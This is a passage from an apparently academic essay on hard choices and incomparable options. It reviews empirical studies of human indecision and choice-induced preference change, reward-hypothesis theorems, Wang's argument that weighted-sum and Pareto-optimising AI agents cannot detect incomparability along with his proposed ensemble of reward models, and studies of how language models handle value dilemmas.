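These studies also do not rule out ignorance as an explanation. Messerli and Reuter argue that if people were merely unsure which career they preferred, the added holiday should have helped them decide. That holds only if they were slightly unsure. Someone who has no idea whether law or art would suit them better will still have no idea when one of the careers comes with two more days of holiday.

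### Strict incomparability and coin tosses

Messerli and Reuter also tried to test whether people regard such options as strictly incomparable. They asked 155 people to compare careers in law and architecture, and about 70 found neither better. These participants said how many extra days of holiday would make them choose one of the careers, and how important holidays were to them. The researchers reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would choose one only for the extra holiday, so those who cared more about holidays should ask for fewer days. Participants asked for about nine days on average, and the number they asked for had almost no relation to how much they valued holidays (r = −0.07). Messerli and Reuter take this as evidence against strict incomparability.

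The inference is doubtful. If two careers are on a par, an improvement still has to be large enough to make one of them better, and someone who values each day more should need fewer days. Both views therefore seem to predict the relation that the study failed to find. The answer scale also ran from 0 to 21 days, and participants could not answer that no number of days would be enough.

The findings about coin tosses are more directly relevant to Chang. Reuter and Messerli asked 146 people whether tossing a coin was an appropriate way to choose between the options they had named. Among those who found the choice hard, 11 of 21 approved of a coin toss for drinks, 11 of 14 for events and 15 of 29 for courses. People who had treated their options as equally good gave similar answers. The importance of the choice made a clearer difference, with 75% approving of a coin toss for choosing where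 to spend a year but only 50% for choosing where to spend 25 years.

Chang thinks that whether a coin toss is fitting depends on whether the options are equally good, not on how important they are. These participants seem to have judged by importance instead, although the groups were too small to detect a modest effect of hardness. Reuter and Messerli acknowledge that the participants' opinions don't show that a coin toss is appropriate. But those opinions do weaken an argument based on the intuition that it is wrong to toss a coin in a hard choice.

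### Indifference or an incomplete preference

All these participants answered questions about imaginary choices. Economists prefer to observe choices with real consequences, and they look for behaviour that indifference can't explain, such as turning down a small bonus attached to one option, or paying to postpone the choice or keep both options open.

Letting people randomise is another such test, but people may choose to randomise either because they can't compare the options or because they like the mixture itself, for instance as a hedge against unknown odds. In the second case their preferences may be complete, with the mixture ranked highest.

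In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) designed experiments to separate these explanations. In the first, about half of the participants made choices that conflict with models that combine complete preferences with certainty independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, never changes which one a person prefers. The conflict could mean that preferences were incomplete or that the principle was false. A second experiment distinguished between the two, and about half of the participants again behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. According to the paper, the pattern is not explained by mistakes, distorted views of probability or a failure to notice small differences.

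The model comes from the economist Truman Bewley. In its basic form, it describes a person who considers a range of probabilities reasonable and prefers one option to another only if it does better under all of them. This closely resembles the earlier account of permissible weights, with probabilities in place of weights. But the experiments have limited bearing on the clinic because they concern gambles with unknown odds, whereas the clinic's manager may know exactly what each plan would do and still be unable to rank them.

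### Declining to choose who gets a kidney

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied a choice much closer to the clinic's. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, knowing only each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In the first study, 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 cases, while another 62 could also answer "flip a coin". The second group gave that answer 30% of the time.

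Many people who asked for a coin toss apparently leaned toward one patient. When people had to choose, the more popular patient in each pair received 83% of the votes. In the group that could decline to choose, the figure was 89% with the coin tosses discarded and 77% with each toss counted as half a vote for each patient. Either method would be a natural way to recover preferences if people tossed a coin only when the patients seemed equal, but neither matched the 83%. For the two groups to match, about 71% of the coin tosses would have to count for the more popular patient.

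McElfresh and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get a kidney when the only difference was that one had three drinks a week and the other four. They report that people forced to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most preferred to toss a coin when that was an option. This doesn't look like incomparability, since one patient has a small advantage and the other has none. People may have thought it unfair to choose a patient because of one drink a week, or may not have wanted to be responsible for the decision.

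In the second study, two groups of 132 people each judged 40 pairs. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. Five of the models describe when a person declines to choose. The table gives the number of people for whom each fitted best, among the 106 who asked for at least one coin toss.

| A person asks for a coin toss when | Best model for |
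|---|---|
| The patients' overall scores are close | 29 people |
| Both patients score high | 22 |
| The patients' overall scores are far apart | 11 |
| Both patients score low | 8 |
| Neither patient is sufficiently better on every feature | 0 |

A small neural network fitted best for another 30 people, though it often predicted new answers badly, and two simple baseline models fitted best for the remaining six. No explanation worked for everyone, and one person's coin toss may mean something different from another's.

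The model in the last row is the closest of the five to a conflict between objectives, but it depends only on the feature on which a patient compares worst and ignores the size of any advantages elsewhere. Someone who used a range of permissible weights would take both into account, and none of the five models describes such a person. The zero in that row therefore doesn't rule out that people treat patients as incomparable. All five models also assume that each participant has a single underlying score for every patient. They can help predict when people will decline to choose, but they can't be used to detect that someone has no overall ranking.

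A later qualitative study of the same kind of decision, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), recorded how people reasoned. In difficult cases, eight participants settled on a single prominent feature. One of them, choosing between a patient with a dependent and a patient who would live ten years longer, explained, "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years". Chang might call this committing to a feature, but it could equally be a tie-breaking rule or drifting towards the feature that is easiest to defend.

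### The free-choice experiment and its flaw

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls, an effect known as spreading. Psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's name for the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. Rejecting something attractive causes this discomfort, and people can relieve it by thinking less of what they rejected.

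Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose someone rates two posters 7 out of 10 but likes one slightly more, and her first ratings were too imprecise to show it. She will probably choose the poster she likes more, which reveals the preference she already had. When she rates them again, that poster is likely to get the higher rating, perhaps 8 against 6.

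Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, confirmed this with simulated participants whose true preferences never changed. Ratings of chosen items still rose relative to those of rejected ones. This gap also grew more after difficult choices than after easy ones, a pattern psychologists had counted as evidence for dissonance.

To measure the problem in people, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose between the two rankings and half chose afterwards. Among students who chose between the rankings, the gap between the chosen and rejected prints widened by an average of 2.20 places. It widened by 1.75 places among those who chose afterwards, even though their choice couldn't have affected their rankings. The difference was not statistically significant.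 In a second study, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose, and the figures were 1.94 and 0.94. This suggests that choosing may have had some effect of its own, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06).

Chen and Risen also offered a proof that the original design always produces spreading. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is false as stated. They constructed a case that meets its assumptions but yields no spreading, or even the reverse. They still agree with Chen and Risen that the design is flawed, because an experiment on preference change should find no change in people whose preferences are fixed.

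### Designs that avoid the flaw

One remedy is the comparison group that chooses only after the second ranking. Another is to stop people's preferences from determining which item counts as chosen. Sharot and colleagues (2010) did this with a "blind choice", in which participants believed they had chosen an item but the experimenters had fixed the outcome in advance. Spreading still occurred. Alós-Ferrer and others used real choices instead. They picked two items at random and offered the first alongside something the participant disliked and the second alongside something the participant liked, so they could predict that the participant would choose the first item over the second. They also found a change in preferences.

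*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that corrected for the flaw, with 2,191 participants in all. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), which psychologists would usually call small to medium. They found no sign that journals had inflated the figure by publishing only positive results.

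The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), a large preregistered experiment with real payoffs, found no support for it in decisions about risk. Still, the corrected studies are good evidence that people often like an item more after choosing it, or after coming to believe they chose it.

### Rationalisation and created reasons

Suppose the clinic's manager posts plan A and thinks more highly of it a month later. She may have committed to treating many patients, or she may have talked herself into a decision she found uncomfortable. Her opinion of plan A would rise in both cases, so we can't tell from the rise which happened.

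The blind-choice result makes it harder to read the effect as a sign of commitment. Participants liked an item more after a choice they had never made, so they can't have committed to it by choosing it. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* describes a similar effect in seven experiments with 189 infants too young to speak. Chang allows that people can commit without being aware of it, but it seems implausible that infants can will a consideration to be a reason. Choosing can evidently change preferences without any commitment, though this doesn't show that adults never commit.

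These experiments also do not match Chang's claim, because they measure liking, which she counts among the given reasons. If choosing plan A made the manager fonder of it, the choice would have triggered a new given reason rather than created a will-based one.

On Chang's account, people can withdraw a commitment at will but not a liking, and a better experiment would use this difference. Researchers could give people a hard choice and randomly assign them to commit to a feature, toss a coin or accept an option that a computer selects. Everyone would then choose between new options that differ in the same feature. If only the first group favoured that feature, and stopped as soon as they withdrew their commitment, a greater liking for the original option would not explain it. But participants might be doing what they thought the researchers wanted, and an instruction to commit may not produce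 a commitment. Researchers couldn't settle whether participants had committed by asking them, since even a sincere answer could be wrong.

Even a clear result would show only that people treat a feature as a reason after committing to it. Raz could accept this and say that they are mistaken or are describing what they want. Measuring behaviour cannot show whether the feature really counts in favour of the option. An experiment could more easily count against Chang's view than support it. If people who said they had committed behaved no differently from people who had tossed a coin, it would be harder to claim that commitment is a familiar part of how people make hard choices.

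## Whether the design of AI agents lets them recognise incomparable options

Unlike people, most AI agents can't report that they are unable to rank two options, because engineers build them to find the best option under some definition of "best". Wang calls this the identification problem and argues that agents built this way can't recognise incomparable options.

### Weighted sums and Pareto sets

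Suppose the clinic's agent has four plans to choose from.

| Plan | Patients treated | Equal access | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5.0 |
| C | 2 | 3.1 | 2.55 |
| D | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Under scalarisation, the agent picks plan A, which has the highest weighted total. The engineer makes all the debatable judgements when setting the scales and weights, before there are any plans to compare.

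Pareto optimisation needs no weights. The agent compares the plans in pairs and removes any plan that is worse than another on one objective and no better on the other. It removes plan C because plan B beats it on both objectives. It keeps the other three because each beats each of the others on one objective and loses on the other. These three plans form the Pareto set, but the agent still has to settle on one schedule. Either a person chooses from the set or the agent falls back on a weighted sum.

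A self-driving car faces a choice like this at every time step. In standard practice, according to Wang, the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest total penalty, a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use. Suppose that passing a cyclist widely has a penalty of 1 for risk and 5 for delay, and passing closely has penalties of 3 and 2. The close pass has the lower total if both weights are 0.5 (2.5 against 3.0), but the wide pass does if risk is weighted 0.7 and delay 0.3 (2.2 against 2.7). Engineers set these weights by running test scenarios, and Wang notes that nobody claims the results are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

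### How transplant policy uses both methods

The allocation of donated livers in the United States shows the two methods working at different levels. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compare seven types of allocation policy. One of them gives most patients a single score:

score = severity of illness − λ × distance from the donor hospital

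Suppose one patient has a severity of 35 and is 500 nautical miles away, while another has a severity of 30 and is 100 nautical miles away, and λ is the number of points deducted per nautical mile. If λ is 0.01, the sicker patient scores higher, by 30 to 29, but if λ is 0.02, the nearer one does, by 28 to 25. Once somebody has set λ, the program can rank everyone on the list, breaking ties by waiting time.

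Setting λ is a different kind of decision. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies 20 times each on patient records from 2010 and 2011, and recorded outcomes such as deaths, transport distance and regional differences in access. They could discard any policy that another one beat, but left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

A variant of the score rounds distance to the nearest 50 nautical miles, so that trivial differences in location don't affect a patient's priority. This makes the program insensitive to some small improvements by creating ties. But one more point for severity would still break a tie, so the rounding doesn't make any patients incomparable.

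A Pareto set also depends on which outcomes are measured and how well the simulation predicts them. In February 2020 the United States adopted a liver allocation policy based on circles around donor hospitals. *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* reports that critics objected that the policy ignored population, since a 150-nautical-mile circle around Philadelphia takes in the whole mid-Atlantic region, while one around Salt Lake City is mostly sparsely populated. *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* adds that the usual liver simulator uses past data to predict which organs patients will accept, and that those data were collected when organs rarely travelled far.

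A committee chose the weights for the score now used nationally to allocate lungs for transplant. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, plotted simulated deaths on the waiting list against the distance organs travelled. Lowering the weight on distance below about 10% made organs travel further without saving many more lives, while raising it above 10% increased deaths considerably. The committee chose 10%, and the policy took effect on 9 March 2023.

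The bend in the curve gave the committee a reason for its choice. A policy at a sharp bend is best under a wide range of exchange rates between deaths and distance, so people who weigh the two differently can still agree on it. On a smoother curve, a different policy would be best at each exchange rate, and the committee would have had a much weaker reason to choose any one of them.

### Wang's identification argument

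Because a weighted sum gives every option a number, the agent ranks or ties every pair and never finds two options incomparable. Pareto optimisation leaves two options unranked whenever each is better on some objective, even if one advantage is far larger than the other. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both Pareto-optimal, though nobody would find the choice between them hard.

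The clinic can have the same problem with pairs of plans. In the table, plan E is new and scores 5 for patients treated and 6 for access. Each pair is a separate choice with no other plans available.

| Pair | Weighted sum, equal weights | Pareto optimisation | With permissible weights from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins, 5.5 to 5.0 | Keeps both | Incomparable |
| A and C | A wins, 5.5 to 2.55 | Keeps both | A is better |
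| A and E | Tie at 5.5 | Keeps both | Incomparable |

If 0.5 were the only permissible weight, plans A and E would be equally good, and Pareto optimisation would still keep both. Pareto optimisation therefore treats incomparable, equal and plainly ranked pairs alike. The weighted sum correctly ranks A above C, but it handles the hard choice between A and B in the same way.

Wang says that no later step in the usual process makes the distinction either. This claim is only about how engineers build agents now. A program that checked the totals at both 0.4 and 0.6 would classify all three pairs correctly, and Wang's own remedy works in much this way. His claim that no current agent can find options incomparable is too broad if a behavioural gap in preferences counts as finding them incomparable. The agents that Thornley and colleagues trained to choose randomly between run lengths have such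 a gap, but they only lack a preference and can't report that a choice is hard.

### Which goals fit a single reward

Mathematical work on reinforcement learning, which trains agents with numerical rewards, supports part of Wang's argument. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of such rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what goals would have to be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. A reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

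- Completeness: the goal ranks or ties every pair.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, which depends only on the event.

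When all five hold, the value of a history h with an event t put before it is

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the event and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is that factor. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference between an apple and a banana from having no preference at all, which breaks completeness. No reward function can therefore exactly express a goal that leaves plans A and B unranked. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can only encode goals that exclude incomparability.

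Goals can also fail to fit a single reward for reasons unrelated to incomparability. Suppose the clinic wants to treat as many patients as possible while keeping expected access at 4.5 or more. Only plan B meets the condition, so the clinic prefers it to plan A. Now suppose the clinic must choose between two coin tosses. The first selects either plan A or a third plan that scores 1 for patients and 9 for access, and the second selects either plan B or that same third plan. The first toss averages 4.5 for patients and 6 for access, and the second averages 2.5 and 7.5. Both meet the condition, so the clinic prefers the first toss, which includes plan A. This reversal violates independence, although the clinic had a clear preference each time. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example.

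Wang cites a 2022 workshop paper by Skalse and Abate, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, for the claim that a single reward function presupposes completeness, but their work seems to support a different point. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) define a multi-objective goal as a total ordering of the agent's possible policies, so their goals are already complete. They prove that a single reward can reproduce such an ordering only if the ordering corresponds to a weighted sum of the original rewards.

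One goal that generally fails their test is to rank options by their worst score. This ranks the clinic's plan D first with 5.1, then plan B with 4 and plan A with 3. No weighted sum puts plan D first. Yet this goal gives each plan a single number, so it can compare D with A and B. The part of Bowling and colleagues' theorem relevant to Wang's purposes is the completeness axiom.

Skalse and Abate also point out that a reward function can make almost any single fixed policy optimal. An engineer could easily write one that makes the agent post plan A every week. The resulting schedule would be permissible, but the reward function would wrongly treat plan B as worse.

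### Goodman's argument from parity

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, starts from Chang's theory and reaches a stronger conclusion, that there are choices AI cannot resolve. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything that matters to one number, and Goodman argues that no number can represent how two options compare when they are on a par.

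Stuart Russell has proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, as a way for machines to learn human values. Goodman thinks it fails because people partly decide what they value by creating reasons when they choose, so before the choice there is no complete reward function to infer. He cites evidence that people construct preferences on the spot and rank two things differently when choosing between them than when pricing each one. This is weak evidence for parity, because those people may be inconsistent. A more specific sign of parity is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice.

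Goodman's main example is a hiring program that has to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for such programs, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a program generally can't meet three common conditions at once, even approximately. Goodman concludes that the definitions are on a par and that people have to commit to one before engineers can build it into a system.

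The proof shows only that the designer has to give something up. Two objectives can conflict even when one clearly matters more. "Equal access" at the clinic could mean that every group has the same chance of an appointment, or that equally ill patients do. If one group is sicker than another, it may be impossible for a schedule to satisfy both definitions, but the clinic could still have good reason to prefer the second. To show that the definitions are on a par, Goodman would have to show that neither is better for a particular purpose and that slightly improving one would not make it better than the other.

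Wang objects that Goodman discusses only two kinds of machine learning and judges machines by a theory of practical reason, even though no algorithm responds to reasons. Wang asks the more modest question of whether an agent can detect that neither of two plans is better, which it could do without being able to commit to one.

### Why random choice is not a sign of a hard choice

Engineers might look for signs of hesitation in the agent instead. Many agents assign a probability to each option, and policy entropy measures how evenly those probabilities are spread:

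H = −Σ p × log₂ p

With two options, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 90% to 10% has about 0.47 bits. Wang explains that high entropy doesn't identify incomparable options, because the split may also be even when the options are equally good or the agent lacks information.

Entropy can also change while the comparison stays the same. A common rule makes each option's probability proportional to e^(score/T), where the engineer sets the "temperature" T. With equal weights, plans A and B score 5.5 and 5.0. When T is 1, the agent picks plan A 62% of the time and the entropy is 0.96 bits. When T is 0.1, it picks plan A more than 99% of the time and the entropy falls to 0.06 bits.

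The small improvement test makes the entropy of an agent's choices more informative. If an agent chooses two options equally often, and still does after one is clearly improved, it probably wasn't treating them as tied. The engineer also needs to check that the agent reliably picks the improved option over the original version, because otherwise it may have missed the improvement. Even then, the result concerns the agent's behaviour and doesn't show that the options themselves are incomparable.

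### What goes wrong when an agent misses a hard choice

Wang describes three problems for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. The blockage problem is that most plausible sets of values have no exact exchange rates. Experts could agree completely about what matters at the clinic, and that no single set of weights is correct, but an agent that uses one weighted sum would still need exact weights. Wang exempts pure utilitarianism and strict orderings of principles, which supposedly leave no hard choices.

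An agent with this limitation can still choose well. If its weight is fixed at 0.5, it always picks a plan that comes first under a permissible weight, so every schedule it posts is defensible. Its complete preferences also protect it from the money pumps that exploit gaps in preferences. The limitation does harm when people need to know that there was an alternative. If the same two plans come up every week, the agent will post plan A every time and the same groups will lose out, whereas a manager who knew that plan B was just as defensible might alternate between them. Wang concedes that older software has the same limitation and that people seem content with it. He thinks the problem matters more for AI agents because they have more general uses and less direct supervision.

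The untrustworthiness problem starts from the example of Sartre's student. We would think something was wrong with him if he had found it easy to choose between his mother and the war, and Wang expects people to be similarly wary of an agent that never finds a choice hard. A thought experiment is weak evidence for this prediction about how people will react, and passengers may well prefer a car that doesn't hesitate. People's trust in an agent is also a poor measure of whether it deserves that trust, because an engineer could add the message "this was a difficult decision" to every schedule without changing how the agent chooses. Patients would have better grounds for trust if the clinic published both plans and the weights that separate them.

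The unreliability problem affects agents that learn from people's choices, and the case for it is stronger. A recorded choice looks the same whether the person already had a preference, formed one by deliberating, or picked arbitrarily, so an agent that learns from it may learn a preference the person never had. In McElfresh and colleagues' kidney study, participants asked for a coin toss in 30% of answers, which would have been recorded as preferences if they had been forced to choose.

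Better data could help distinguish equal options from incomparable ones, since researchers can offer improved versions of the options and see whether people's choices change. But this may take a lot of data. As Goodman notes, inverse reinforcement learning often assumes that people choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its utility. Under this assumption, if two options have equal utility and one then gains 0.05, its share of choices rises from 50% to only 51.2%. A researcher would need about 12,500 independent choices for an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the 5% significance level. If no shift appeared in a smaller sample, the options could be either equal or incomparable.

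Wang also doubts that surveys can fill the gap, because most people don't distinguish incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. Messerli and Reuter's small improvement studies partly avoid this problem, but their puzzling results for discounted drinks suggest that such surveys still need careful checks.

### Reward models that must agree

As a remedy, Wang proposes an ensemble, a set of models that work on the same problem. Ensembles usually combine their members' answers by voting or averaging. In Wang's version, each model is a weighted sum with slightly different weights, and the agent prefers one option to another only if all the models agree. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare permissible preference orderings to members of a jury.

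Two models are enough for plans A and B, one with a weight of 0.4 on patients treated and the other with 0.6.

| Patients treated under plan A | Totals at 0.4 (A, B) | Totals at 0.6 (A, B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.00, 5.20 | 6.00, 4.80 | Models split: hard choice |
| 8.1 | 5.04, 5.20 | 6.06, 4.80 | Models split: hard choice |
| 8.6 | 5.24, 5.20 | 6.36, 4.80 | Both prefer A |

The agent passes the small improvement test, because raising plan A's score to 8.1 leaves the split in place, while raising it to 8.6 removes it. The agent needs no models with weights between 0.4 and 0.6, because plan A's lead over plan B is 7w − 3, where w is the weight on patients treated. This lead is linear in w, so if plan A leads at both ends, it also leads everywhere in between.

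With more plans, two models may miss one that is best at a weight between theirs. Suppose plan F scores 5.18 on both objectives. The model at 0.4 ranks plan B first and the model at 0.6 ranks plan A first, but plan F would beat both plans at a weight of 0.42. An agent that considers only each model's top-ranked plan would discard plan F. It could keep plan F by comparing the plans in pairs, but if plan D were the compromise on offer instead, pairwise comparison would keep that plan too, although it isn't first at any weight. The designer therefore has to choose between Levi's stricter test and Sen's looser one.

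Wang distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation, which also considers a range of weights. Robust optimisation treats one set of weights as correct but unknown, and a common version chooses the option whose worst total is highest. Over the range from 0.4 to 0.6, the lowest totals are 5.0 for plan A, 4.8 for plan B and 5.1 for plan D, so this version would post plan D. Wang's agent would instead report a hard choice, because he thinks there is no correct set of weights.

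The agent can't tell on its own which of these views applies. The models would produce the same numbers if the designer had included 0.4 and 0.6 because nobody knew the true weight, but a split between them would then mean uncertainty rather than incomparability. The ensemble detects incomparability only if the designer has already decided that every weight in the range is permissible.

### Where the range ends

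The designer also decides where the range of weights stops. If the lower weight is 0.45 instead of 0.4, plan A leads by 5.25 to 5.10 at that weight and also wins at 0.6, so the choice is no longer hard, although neither plan has changed. The lead changes at a weight of about 0.43, so whether the agent needs to consult anyone could depend on whether 0.42 is considered a reasonable weight.

The choice of scale has a similar effect. Relabelling plan B's access score as 9, as in the first clinic example, makes plan B win at 0.4 and tie with plan A at 0.6, so plan A never leads. The range and the scales have to be set together, and the ensemble can't supply either.

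This isn't a reason to go back to a single weight, because choosing one requires an even more exact judgement. But the agent should report more than "hard". It could say that plan A is better if patient numbers get more than 43% of the weight, and let the reader judge whether a lower figure is reasonable. People may find it easier to set the range by discussing results. Papalexopoulos and colleagues built a tool in which policymakers entered targets for deaths, distance and access, and it found weights that would meet those targets or come as close as possible.

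### Options that are different but equally good

Wang says that the models will all report a tie when two options are completely identical. Otherwise ties are very hard to get. Suppose one plan leads another by p points on patients treated and by q points on access, with a negative number if it trails. The difference between their totals is

w × p + (1 − w) × q

If two plans tie at two different weights, and there are only two objectives, the plans must have the same score on each objective. Plans with different scores can therefore tie at one weight at most, so they can't tie throughout a range. Plans A and E tie at a weight of 0.5, but E wins at 0.4 and A wins at 0.6, so the agent reports a hard choice.

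Allowing near-ties doesn't solve this. At 0.4, plan E leads plan A by 0.6, so the agent would have to treat any difference up to 0.6 as a tie. It would then also treat plans A and A+ as tied, although A+ is plainly better.

The ensemble recognises ties between plans that differ only in ways outside its objectives, such as which rooms they use. With three or more objectives, it can also recognise some ties between plans with different scores. For example, if the clinic always gives adults and children the same weight, and only the weight on access varies, two plans with the same access score tie when one treats five adults and three children and the other treats three adults and five children.

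The limit is more serious if different options can be equally good without an exact exchange rate, because the agent will then ask for help with some choices where a coin toss would do. If equality requires an exact rate, the ensemble is right not to rank plans A and E as equal, since a range of permissible weights means there is no exact rate. In either case, the agent distinguishes incomparable options from equal ones mainly by rarely ranking options as equal.

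### Whether engineers could build it

Wang does not test whether his proposal is technically feasible. Part of it looks easy when the agent has a list of options with known scores, because checking another set of weights takes only a little arithmetic. Comparing whole policies is harder but still possible. Papalexopoulos and colleagues sampled 10,000 sets of weights at random and predicted the results of each to study how blood type affected access to donor lungs. They wanted to see how outcomes varied and did not require the weightings to agree, but an ensemble would need the same kind of calculation.

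Agents that plan many steps ahead are a harder case, because each set of weights may call for a different plan from the first step. Wang expects an ensemble to be slower and more expensive, which makes it less suitable for a car. He suggests adapting techniques from robust optimisation, including a 2025 method by Zaiyan Xu and colleagues for aligning language models. Researchers are also extending the kinds of goal that agents can learn. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes work from 2025 on agents that can pursue goals such as keeping a total within a given range. Such a goal still ranks being inside the range above being outside it, so it makes agents more flexible but doesn't let them leave options unranked.

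Reward models trained on people's choices differ partly because people weigh the objectives differently and partly because training is imperfect, and either can make the models in an ensemble disagree about plans A and B. Before treating that disagreement as a sign that the plans are incomparable, an engineer should check that every model ranks plan A above plan C and plan A+ above plan A. If the models disagree about those easy choices, their disagreement about A and B is probably just error.

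## How language models behave when values conflict

Wang's argument about identification concerns agents that optimise, such as the planner in a self-driving car. Many newer agents run on large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language model can easily write that a choice is hard. Researchers have presented these models with many thousands of value conflicts, and how to interpret the answers depends partly on whether a model is choosing anything when it answers.

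### Whether a language model makes a choice

Wang thinks a language model that recommends Lisbon over Barcelona is playing the part of a decision-maker by predicting what text comes next. The model itself won't save money or enjoy the seafood. Researchers also find it hard to interpret what happens inside the model as weighing one consideration against another. Wang says the same of language-model agents that take actions directly, because they have the same structure.

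Such agents are a harder case for him than a travel adviser because they can act as well as advise. They now work on real computer systems for hours at a time. Suppose the clinic gives one access to its booking system, and it reads the forecasts, posts plan A and cancels the appointments that no longer fit. Nobody checks its decisions before they affect patients.

Wang counts the planner in a self-driving car as a decision-maker, even though it only adds up penalties and the car gets nothing out of a comfortable ride. He therefore can't exclude the language model just because it only predicts text or has no personal stake in the outcome. He has a better argument from evidence, since an engineer can point to the terms for safety and comfort in the planner's sum, and nobody can readily do the same for a language model. This could change as methods for examining models improve. Mazeika, Yin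 and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, already claim to find internal structures through which models rank outcomes.

The agent's output decides who gets an appointment, which matters more to the clinic's patients. Wang accepts that studies of language models as decision-makers deserve attention, but argues that none shows a model recognising two options as incomparable.

### Dilemmas with two right answers

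*Right vs. Right* by Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), an early study of this kind, tested 20 models that newer ones have since replaced. It used 1,730 dilemmas written by GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, each setting truth against loyalty, the individual against the community, the short term against the long term, or justice against mercy. In one, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife and can either keep his secret or urge him to confess.

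The answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 depended more on the wording of the question than on the order of the options. Each model tested received every dilemma in four forms, made up of two wordings with the actions in both orders. One wording was a request to pick an action, and the other was a question about whether the first action was better than the second. When only the order changed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the same action 96.1% of the time and GPT-3.5 94.8% of the time. Across all four forms, agreement fell to 82.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 68.7% for GPT-3.5.

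Yuan and colleagues then worked out which values the models favoured, using only the dilemmas where a model gave the same answer to all four forms. The models chose truth over loyalty in 93.48% of these cases, the long term over the short term in 83.69%, and the community over the individual in 72.37%. The figure for justice and mercy is 68.49%, but the paper gives mercy as the favoured value in one place and justice in another.

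Dropping the inconsistent answers removes noise, but it also removes the dilemmas most likely to be hard, because an agent that finds two options incomparable may well choose differently depending on the wording. The filter discards about 31% of GPT-3.5's dilemmas, so the strong preferences describe only the remaining cases.

In another part of the study, which comes closer to an improvement test, the researchers added a bad consequence to the action a model had chosen and a good one to the alternative. GPT-4o switched in only 5.6% of dilemmas, while the much smaller Qwen2-7B switched in 31.9%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to follow duties regardless of the outcome. A large enough improvement to one option should settle a hard choice, so a model that keeps its original choice despite such an improvement isn't treating the options as closely balanced, unless it is largely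 ignoring the added text.

The same models often changed their choice when the prompt stated that the other value was more important. GPT-4o switched in 71.0% of dilemmas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 83.1%. Their rankings therefore look like defaults that a prompt can usually override.

### Whether larger models have complete preferences

Mazeika and colleagues asked whether a single utility function could describe everything a model prefers. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and told the models to reply only "A" or "B". They asked about pairs in both orders and pooled the answers. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

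P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger models answered more decisively, and their answers contained fewer cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The largest models were clearly not guessing.

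*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) later replicated the work with seven newer models, and the fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. This still leaves room for gaps, because a model could choose at random for about 11% of pairs if the ranking predicted all the others perfectly. The paper also reports a mismatch between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour.

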